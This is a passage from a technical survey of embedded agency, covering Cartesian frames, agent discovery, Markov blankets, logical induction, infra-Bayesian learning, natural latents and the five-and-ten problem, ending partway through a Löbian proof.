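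Lewandowski and colleagues report these results as curves with error bars, without significance tests. They also suggest a partial explanation for the gap that is unrelated to adaptation. Training through 10 steps of a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, which can be unstable. Depth is also not an obvious measure of capacity here, since a stack of linear layers still computes a linear function. The experiments provide some evidence about which networks can keep learning, but they do not test the boundary condition, because the agent has no environment on the other side of a boundary.

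### Putting many boundaries on one world

A third approach is to allow many boundaries and study how they relate. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of possible environments, and the dot is a function that takes an option and an environment and returns a world. A frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. The table below shows an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), where u and n stand for umbrella and no umbrella, and r and s for rain and sun.

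| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | ur | us |
| Do not carry | nr | ns |
| Carry only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Carry only if it is dry | nr | us |

This frame describes an agent that knows the weather before it decides. An agent without that knowledge has only the options "carry" and "do not carry".

A property of the world, such as rain, is the set of worlds that have it. The agent *controls* a property if one of its rows lies entirely inside the set and another lies entirely outside. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella, because "carry" gives ur and us while "do not carry" gives nr and ns. Only the agent that knows the weather controls whether it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, which is the set {ur, ns}. Neither controls the rain, because every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

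The agent *observes* a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. More exactly, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent must have an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ in worlds with the property and the same result as $a_1$ in worlds without it. The informed agent observes rain, so it can, for example, combine "carry" and "do not carry" into "carry only if it rains". The uninformed agent has no such option. The definition does not involve sensors or a moment at which information arrives.

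In any frame with at least one environment, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose an agent observes a property $S$, but in some environment $e$, option $a_0$ leads to a world in $S$ and $a_1$ leads to a world outside it. Since the agent observes $S$, it has an option that copies $a_1$ if the world is in $S$ and $a_0$ if it is not. In $e$, this option cannot lead to a world in $S$, because it would then match $a_1$, which leads outside. Nor can it lead outside $S$, because it would then match $a_0$, which leads inside. This is a contradiction, so within any one environment an observable property must hold for every option or for none. A controllable property always holds for some options and fails for others, so it cannot be observable. Garrabrant sees this as the beginnings of a direction of time, since the facts an agent can observe seem to come before the facts it can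 control.

The boundary can now move while the four worlds stay the same. If the agent and the weather merge into one agent, the table has a single column with four rows, one for each world. This agent controls every property that holds in some of the worlds and not in others, and it observes none of them. For a powerless bystander, the table has a single row with four columns. The bystander controls none of these properties and observes all of them, because an agent with only one option trivially meets the definition of observing. The mathematics is symmetric between agent and environment, so transposing the table makes the weather the agent and the person with the umbrella its environment.

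The definitions also give strange results when the agent's existence is uncertain. Suppose the original table has a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent now controls nothing, because none of its options prevents the meteor. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella unless there is a meteor. It also counts as observing the meteor, even though the agent never exists in that world, because its options make no difference there.

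Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a later paper with the same title, explain how to compare frames. Suppose a driver can take a seaside road or a highway, and then discovers a country road. Each of her old options corresponds to an option in the new table, with the same outcome in each kind of weather. A mapping of this kind, called a morphism, shows that the agent in the new frame is at least as strong as the one in the old. In general, a morphism from $(A,E,\cdot)$ to $(B,F,\star)$ is a pair of functions $g: A\to B$ and $h: F\to E$ such that

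$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. Options map forwards and environments map backwards. The theory can also treat a company, its sales department and a personal assistant as agents at once, some of them contained in others. This gives it a way to represent the parts that the seventh requirement asks for, although the frames do not contain the beliefs or goals over which parts might conflict.

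Frames also help with the first requirement. Garrabrant describes a frame's rows as ways the agent can be, rather than actions. In Soares's example of the box with a thermometer, a frame could have separate rows for an agent that stays cool and one that overheats, even if both send the same signals to their hands.

But each frame is still dualistic, because the agent in it is separate from its environment and free to choose any row. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges this, and presents each frame as one way of looking at a world that does not itself contain the division. The theory also does not cover what the agent does or should do. In the five-and-ten problem, a frame would list the two options as rows and take as given the outcome of the one the agent will not choose.

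### Searching a system for agents

A modeller can test a whole system for agents instead of choosing a boundary first. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this test, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

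The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right on ice, and it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. These two numbers swap if the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, or if the ice is so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75. A mouse that learns of either change will start trying to go left.

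To detect this, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to an ordinary causal model. Each variable, such as the mouse's position, gets a *mechanism variable* that sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's decision is its decision rule. An experimenter changes the other mechanisms one at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes in response. Each change the experimenter makes must last many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. One of their algorithms builds a causal graph from such experiments, and another uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They prove the algorithms are correct under stated assumptions.

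What counts as an agent depends on how much of a system's history the modeller includes. If someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. A policy with a memory might still adapt during a single run, as Lewandowski's automaton can. Including the creation process in the agent fits Orseau and Ring's view that the genuine choice lies with whoever writes the initial program.

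The method also requires someone to alter each mechanism and measure the result. This is easy in a software simulation, but an agent using the method to locate itself in the world would have to experiment on its own decision rule. The method is therefore more useful to people who study agents from the outside than to an embedded agent.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs (2022)* takes a machine as it is, regardless of how it was created, and looks for a consistent interpretation of the machine's internal states on which it is solving a POMDP. This is more permissive, since even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation on which it influences the hidden state, though it has no effect on its actual environment.

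#### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once the values of the blanket are known, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. With $I$, $O$ and $B$ for inside, outside and blanket,

$$P(I,O\mid B)=P(I\mid B)\,P(O\mid B)$$

Active inference, a theory that describes agents as minimising a quantity called free energy, uses Markov blankets to separate an agent from its environment. Defining a blanket does not require specifying the agent's actions or goals first, and statistical tests can in principle identify one.

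Markov blankets are too common to identify agents. In the Game of Life, take any block of 10 × 10 cells and the two rings around it, which contain 96 cells. No cell in the block touches a cell beyond the rings. If the starting states of the cells are independent, the full history of the rings is a Markov blanket for the block, whether the block contains a complicated machine or nothing. A single ring is enough to predict the block's next state from its current one, but it isn't a blanket. Each cell in a single ring has neighbors on both sides, so if it comes alive with only one live neighbor inside the block, the other two it needed must have been in the ring or outside it. The inside and outside can therefore remain dependent even when the ring's full history is known.

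Whether a blanket exists also depends on the variables in the model, since merging or omitting some of them can create a blanket or destroy one. A blanket around fixed cells, like the boundary of an embedded automaton, does not follow an agent that moves. To pick out agents, a theory of blankets needs a further condition on what happens inside them. Minimizing free energy is one candidate, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that it favors actions that lead to highly predictable states, while interactivity discourages such states when they are simple.

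### Whether anything fixes the boundary

All these methods leave something for the modeller to choose, whether a utility function, a region, a frame or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They use a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle.

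Where to draw the agent's boundary is partly the modeller's choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the agent in a reinforcement learning system could be the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang showing that the optimal policy can depend on which one the modeller picks. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. In their thermostat example, the method identifies an agent only if the model includes a variable for the designers' plans.

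Goals are harder to identify, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and any behavior is consistent with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that gives a different action for each input adapts in the sense that its actions change with its inputs, but the function from inputs to actions stays fixed.

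Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. The argument is convincing that a frame must be chosen, but weaker on their further claim that the choice is arbitrary. They suggest that one could select the frame that predicts or explains a system best, and for someone who wants predictions, some frames will be much better than others. In physics, an object's speed depends on the observer, but exact rules convert one observer's measurement into another's. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency yet. Morphisms between Cartesian frames may be a start, though they relate only options and outcomes, not goals. Until there are rules, a modeller can at least redraw the boundary and check whether a conclusion still holds.

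In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to another boundary, between software and the machine that runs it. What a program does depends on how the hardware interprets it. If $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the rest of reality, the result is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a claim about how well $f_1$ performs means nothing until someone specifies $f_2$. Bennett calls ignoring this dependence *computational dualism*, by analogy with Descartes, who thought the pineal gland turned mental events into physical ones.

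His example is AIXI. Changing the universal machine $U$ adds at most a constant number of errors to Solomonoff induction's predictions, but it can permanently harm an agent that acts. For example, a bad choice of $U$ can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy forever. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only if the measure of intelligence uses the same $U$ as AIXI does.

Bennett's alternative starts with a set of possible states of the environment and does not define a separate agent. A *declarative program* is any set of states, and it is true of the states it contains. An *abstraction layer* is a finite vocabulary of such programs, for instance all those that concern one computer. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs describable in this vocabulary, and a policy is a statement that limits the possible outputs. When several policies fit the examples, Bennett prefers the weakest,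 the one compatible with the most other statements in the vocabulary. He argues that no other rule for choosing a policy allows learning from fewer examples.

This removes the boundary between program and interpreter, but the results still depend on the modeller's choices. The argument for weak policies assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. Changing the vocabulary changes the tasks and can change which policy is weakest. Bennett calls the abstraction layer a bottleneck on intelligence, and his upper bound on intelligent behavior applies to a fixed layer. A claim about one of his policies therefore has to specify the vocabulary, just as a claim about AIXI has to specify $U$.

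## Forming beliefs about a world too large to model

An agent smaller than its world has to form beliefs about a world it cannot fully model. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents rest on realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true world nonzero probability. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. A hypothesis class that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large for the agent to use, because the world performs far more computation than the agent can.

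### What remains without realizability

One guarantee survives. A Bayesian agent predicts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. If $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $h(x)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to a string of observations $x$, the mixture is $\xi(x)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,h(x)$. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and $\xi(x)\ge\pi(h)\,h(x)$. Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the signs gives

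$$-\log \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log h(x)+\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

$-\log\xi(x)$ is the agent's log loss, a penalty in bits for giving a low probability to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if the agent gave the event a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave 1/4. The agent's total loss can therefore exceed that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$. If $h$ has a prior of 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits over the whole history, however long the history is and whether or not any of the hypotheses is true.

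Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of AIXI's hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts according to their track records. On this reading, AIXI does not have to assume that the world is computable, because in any world its predictions are worse than any computable predictor's by at most a bounded amount.

This guarantee does not extend to actions. Two predictors can be scored on the same history, but an agent that had acted on a different hypothesis would have had a different history, and the bound does not cover the reward in that history. The optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One applies if the environment is drawn from AIXI's prior. Demski and Garrabrant call this result fairly trivial because it nearly repeats AIXI's definition. Another is for a variant that uses Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs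 and acts on it for a while. In the long run, this variant does as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a program with access to random numbers.

Even for predictions, the bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, which may all be bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, a heads-chance of 1/3 and a heads-chance of 2/3, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so

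$$\frac{P(2/3)}{P(1/3)}=2^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

The difference between heads and tails is a random walk. It almost surely returns to zero infinitely often and passes every bound in both directions, so the odds never settle. A surplus of ten heads gives odds of 1024 to 1 for a false hypothesis, and after 100 tosses, heads or tails lead by at least ten more than a third of the time. With more evidence, the agent tends to become more confident but no more accurate. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 is ordinary and gives odds of $2^{100}$ to 1.

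An agent convinced of the 2/3 hypothesis would pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, but the coin is fair, so the ticket is worth 50 cents. The loss bound still holds, since the agent's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But the average loss under either hypothesis is 1.085 bits per toss, compared with exactly 1 bit under the true hypothesis.

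The agent swings endlessly between the two hypotheses because they are equally far from the truth. If it considered 0.4 and 2/3 instead, it would become permanently certain of 0.4, which is closer to the truth but still false.

Demski and Garrabrant list several other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may not be calibrated, as when it gives heads a probability of 67% and heads comes up half the time. Its estimates of averages and of latent variables (quantities it infers but does not observe, such as the coin's bias) may be arbitrarily bad. It may also get causal structure wrong, for example by concluding that one event causes another because none of its hypotheses includes their common cause.

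The usual response in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and only ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why these guarantees have had limited success for agents that act. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic problem usually requires an impractical amount of data. Bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", with unknown payoffs, are little better. The shortfall from the best strategy grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so the guarantee is useless if the class is large.

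### Logical induction

Even an agent with a true hypothesis is in difficulty if it cannot work out the consequences that Bayes' rule needs.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent cannot form stable beliefs about mathematics by treating it as another uncertain subject and updating on each theorem as it is proved. By an extension of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the beliefs of an agent using it oscillate wildly as it learns new theorems, much like those of the agent with the coin.

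A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose, known as a Dutch book. But an agent can only avoid every Dutch book if it knows every consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask for less. They require protection only against bookmakers whose computing time is limited. Their model has three parts:

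- A *deductive process* publishes theorems, adding more each day.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1,\mathbb{P}_2,\dots$, one for each day, which give every sentence of mathematics a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so its price serves as the reasoner's probability for it.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, given the prices.

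A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

*Logical Induction* and its shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), show that a computable market of this kind exists for every deductive process. For any trader, there are prices at which it does not trade. The algorithm lists all the traders, combines them into a "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day, and sets prices that leave the supertrader nothing to gain.

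The criterion constrains the prices of sentences that nobody has proved yet. Suppose a fast program prints one new theorem every day, but the proofs take longer and longer to find. If the price of each new theorem stayed near 0.5, a simple trader could buy each one and gain about 0.5 when its proof arrived. The prices of new theorems must therefore approach 1, often long before the deductive process reaches the proofs. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in which sentences are true, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. For example, the price of "this digit of π is a 7", for digits too remote to compute in time, should approach one tenth. *Logical Induction* also proves results about calibration and about the market's prices for statements about its own prices.

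Most of these guarantees only hold in the long run. A price may be badly wrong on any given day, and a trader that joins the supertrader on day one million cannot correct earlier prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory places no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimate of how much computation it needs for a task. The criterion also doesn't ensure good decisions, because the market learns from settled bets, and a bet about the results of an action never settles if the agent never takes that action.

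Logical induction meets much of the capacity requirement, because a reasoner with finite computing time can give sensible probabilities to claims it has no time to check. However, the reasoner takes no actions, and the picture of it is still dualistic. Theorems reach the market through a fixed channel that the market cannot influence, and nothing in the world can damage the traders or make their computation harder.

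### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. Its hypotheses describe some features of the world and leave others open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy 2025) gives the example of a moving car. The laws of physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, and a predictor can learn these limits without assuming anything about the driver.

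An ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over outcomes, while an infra-Bayesian one gives a set of them. In the simplest version, this is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. It treats the choice between them as Knightian uncertainty, the kind that nobody can sensibly quantify, and picks the action whose worst case is best. With $K$ for the credal set and $r(a,b)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $b$, the rule is

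$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in K}\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu}[r(a,b)]$$

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. It can choose one of three options: a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure payment of 0.35. Each option's expected payment changes linearly with the chance of heads, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to find its lowest and highest values.

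| Option | Heads-chance 0.4 | Heads-chance 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bet on tails | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sure payment | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Choose heads or tails at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the first three options, the agent takes the bet on heads. It prefers the sure payment to the bet on tails, although a Bayesian who gave equal weight to every probability of heads in the range would value the tails bet at 0.45. The last row shows that the agent can do better still by randomising. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that a random choice can have a better worst case than any fixed one, whereas a Bayesian never gains by randomising.

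The guarantee of 0.50 assumes that whatever sets the coin's bias cannot observe the outcome of the agent's random choice. If it could, it would set the chance of heads to 0.4 when the agent chose heads and 0.7 when the agent chose tails, and the agent would average only 0.35. A dualistic model can treat the agent's random choices as private, but an embedded agent has to make them with a physical process that other parts of the world may be able to observe.

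This agent has a true hypothesis about the fair coin, unlike the one that considered only 1/3 and 2/3. Its hypothesis would remain true even if the chance of heads varied from toss to toss for reasons too complex to model, as long as that chance stayed within the range. Realizability still requires some hypothesis in the class to be true, but this is now much easier to satisfy. However, looser hypotheses give weaker guarantees. An agent that allowed every chance of heads from 0 to 1 could never be wrong, but it would value both bets at 0 and would take any sure payment instead, unless it could randomise in private. A modeller therefore has to find constraints that are loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful, because the theory does not provide them.

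#### Updating without abandoning the plan

Choosing by the worst case makes learning harder. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and bets on red or blue, winning 1 if the bet is right. A plan to bet on blue wins with every ball that isn't red, so its chance of winning is exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red might win only 1/3 of the time, because there might be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

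Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the chance of red would be at least 1/3, but the chance of blue might be zero, because all 60 balls might be yellow. The agent would switch to red and abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent stood to win in the cases it has now ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a pair $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a measure over histories and $b$ is an offset. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair becomes

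$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(m\,\mathbf{1}_L,\;\;b+m((1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,g)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 in histories where $L$ happens and 0 elsewhere, $g$ gives the reward of each complete history, and $m(\cdot)$ is the total of a quantity weighted by $m$. The first part removes the histories that did not happen, and the second adds their expected reward to the offset. If $k$ of the balls are blue, betting on blue is now worth $k/90$ plus an offset of $(60-k)/90$, which is 2/3 for every $k$. Betting on red is worth $30/90+(60-k)/90$, which falls to 1/3 when $k$ is 60. The agent sticks to blue. (A final rescaling does not change the ranking.)

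#### The regret bounds

The main results concern bandit problems in which each hypothesis $h$ gives a credal set $h(x)$ for every arm $x$. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows for that arm. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=T\,\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

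Regret thus compares the agent with someone who knows the true constraint but not what the adversary will do within it. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives an algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for hypothesis classes with a suitable linear structure. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, falling to about a tenth when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

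In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended this to episodic reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, where they improved an earlier bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Their estimation method, like logical induction, imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and a bettor whose hypothesis is true reliably profits when the market's predictions violate it. Total wealth is fixed, so the predictions cannot violate a true hypothesis for long. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates the agent's rewards.

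Their results also partly address the complaint that worst-case agents are too timid. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the best of their guarantees. If the coin's chance of heads stays between 0.6 and 0.7, and the class includes that hypothesis, the agent learns to earn at least about 0.6 per round.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* leaves out probabilities and rewards. The learner predicts a set of possible labels, and its prediction is correct if the set contains the observed label and nothing the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is bounded by a constant, proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, or proportional to $N$, depending on the hypothesis class. This result again assumes the true set-valued hypothesis is in the class.

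None of these bandit and reinforcement-learning bounds came with an efficient algorithm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak supplied one for the special case in which the constraints are linear and the arms and outcomes each fill a ball. It runs in polynomial time and has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. They originally had a bound of $T^{2/3}$, and credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving it. But the problem becomes NP-hard, and so presumably intractable, if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. The simplex case is an ordinary one, since the probabilities over a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex.

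#### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems whose state doesn't change. In one experiment, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds the correct probability of 99% did equally well, while one that gave them a probability of 1% had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

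The claim in the paper's title therefore depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. In another experiment, the Bayesian agents have priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as their own agent. The experiments show that the update rule can run on a computer and that caution has the expected advantages and disadvantages. They don't test an agent in a world too large for it to model, because the agent's hypotheses cover every world in the experiments.

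Infra-Bayesianism meets the capacity requirement in principle, since a true constraint can be much simpler than the world that satisfies it. It also makes the hypothesis-class requirement easier to approach, because a hypothesis can leave open what other agents will do, whereas the usual theory needs a prior that gives some probability to the way they really behave. But the bandit results assume that the arms, observations and reward function are fixed in advance and that another round always follows. An agent that destroyed itself would have no later rounds in which to reduce its average regret. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an extension of the theory that tries to remove the fixed channels for actions and observations.

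### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies an idea similar to logical induction directly to choices. Rational agents are usually assumed to be logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of their beliefs. The paper drops this assumption because it leads to contradictions if the environment can contain a description of the agent, as it does when other players predict what the agent will do.

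Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. A hypothesis here is an efficient program that recommends an option and estimates its reward, but need not describe the world. The agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that estimate high rewards and actually achieve them. The agent also makes its own reward estimates, which must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

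Suppose the agent chooses every day between a sure reward of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is even, with a new digit each day. One hypothesis recommends the bet and estimates a reward of 0.5. The agent tests it, finds that the bets pay about 0.5 on average, and can't keep settling for 0.4. Another hypothesis recommends the same bet but estimates 0.9. It fails its tests, so the agent may ignore it. The agent never has to compute a digit or hold a complete model of arithmetic.

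The approach also lets the agent compare options by trying them instead of calculating what would happen if it did. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking the ten and estimates a reward of ten would pass every test. The approach meets the capacity requirement and, for recurring decisions, much of the requirement to compare options.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for agents that play against each other. A folk theorem shows that many different outcomes can persist in a repeated game. The theory therefore allows for cooperation between such agents but does not predict a single outcome.

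The theory is still dualistic in how it tests hypotheses. Something has to present the agent with a list of options, return a reward and then present the next problem, whatever the agent did. The theory scores a choice only by the reward that directly follows it, so a test that destroyed the agent's memory would count as no worse than one that returned no reward. Testing every hypothesis infinitely often, as the theory requires, is therefore dangerous for an agent that can break.

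### When the concepts change

The methods so far take the agent's vocabulary as given. But a small agent needs rough models of things such as tables and chairs alongside more detailed models. Demski and Garrabrant find that standard probability theory offers no good account of how to move between them. It does not determine when a switch is worth the computation, and models at different levels may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since rough models are only approximations, or it may be a sign that one of the models is seriously wrong.

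The problem is worse in an ontological crisis, when the agent's beliefs may have improved but its goal no longer refers to anything. People's values seem to survive most changes in physical theory because, as Demski and Garrabrant suggest, everything people value exists only in high-level models. For example, people still care about their friends after learning that friends are made of quarks. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen to values when the high-level model changes.

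Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that anyone can observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable in someone's model of them. In its exact form, $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
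- **Redundancy.** Either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is enough on its own to determine $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a box of gas is roughly such a variable. A thermometer at either end can measure it, and someone who knows it can't predict the motion of the molecules at one end any better by also observing the motion at the other.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains the connection between them with a different latent, $\Lambda'$. By redundancy, $\Lambda$ is a function of each variable alone, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$. Since $\Lambda'$ explains the whole connection, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Two independent quantities can only be certain to be equal if both are constant, so $\Lambda$ must be constant once $\Lambda'$ is known. The value of $\Lambda'$ therefore determines the value of $\Lambda$,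 and anyone who has the second model can translate the concept from the first. Wentworth and Lorell show that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee translation.

An agent can use this to prepare for a better theory that it doesn't yet have. If its goal refers to temperature, the goal should survive a change from the theory that heat is a fluid to the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, because the new theory must also explain why thermometers at both ends agree. This reasoning wouldn't protect a goal that referred to the fluid itself.

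The guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, and an agent usually changes its theory because some predictions failed. The agent must also find out which of its concepts are natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as hard work. Their result helps with the capacity requirement, since it identifies summaries that a small agent can safely rely on, and with the requirement about successors, who may think in different terms. But it starts from a dualistic setup, in which both models describe the same observable variables from outside, and those variables include neither the observers nor the effects of their observing.

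## Comparing options when only one will be taken

An embedded agent has no function from actions to outcomes that $\arg\max$ could search, and it may be able to work out what it will do before it acts. If it knows that it will not take action $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and the usual way of predicting a result $B$ of that action gives

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\wedge A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

A standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code can hardly avoid knowing which action it will take, because it knows everything that follows from that code. An agent that is not logically omniscient may still happen to deduce its own action.

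Division by zero is the milder form of the problem because it leaves the agent with no answer, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the agent can get a definite answer that is wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant represent the agent and the world as two programs that can refer to each other's source code. In outline, they are:

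```
A():  search all proofs up to some large limit
      if one of them proves
          "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
          for some x, y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:   return 5
      otherwise:                                    return 10

U():  if A() = 10:  return 10
      if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent, `A`, takes either 5 or 10, and the world, `U`, pays it that amount. The agent looks for a proof that taking 5 leads to more money than taking 10. If it finds one, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes 5, even though 5 is less than 10.

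The reason is Löb's theorem: if a formal system proves that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then it proves $P$. With $\square$ for "is provable",

$$\square(\square P\to P)\to\square P$$

Let $P$ be the sentence "if `A` outputs 5 then `U` outputs 5, and if `A` outputs 10 then `U` outputs 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. A long enough search finds it. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so `A` outputs 5.
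3. `U` then outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
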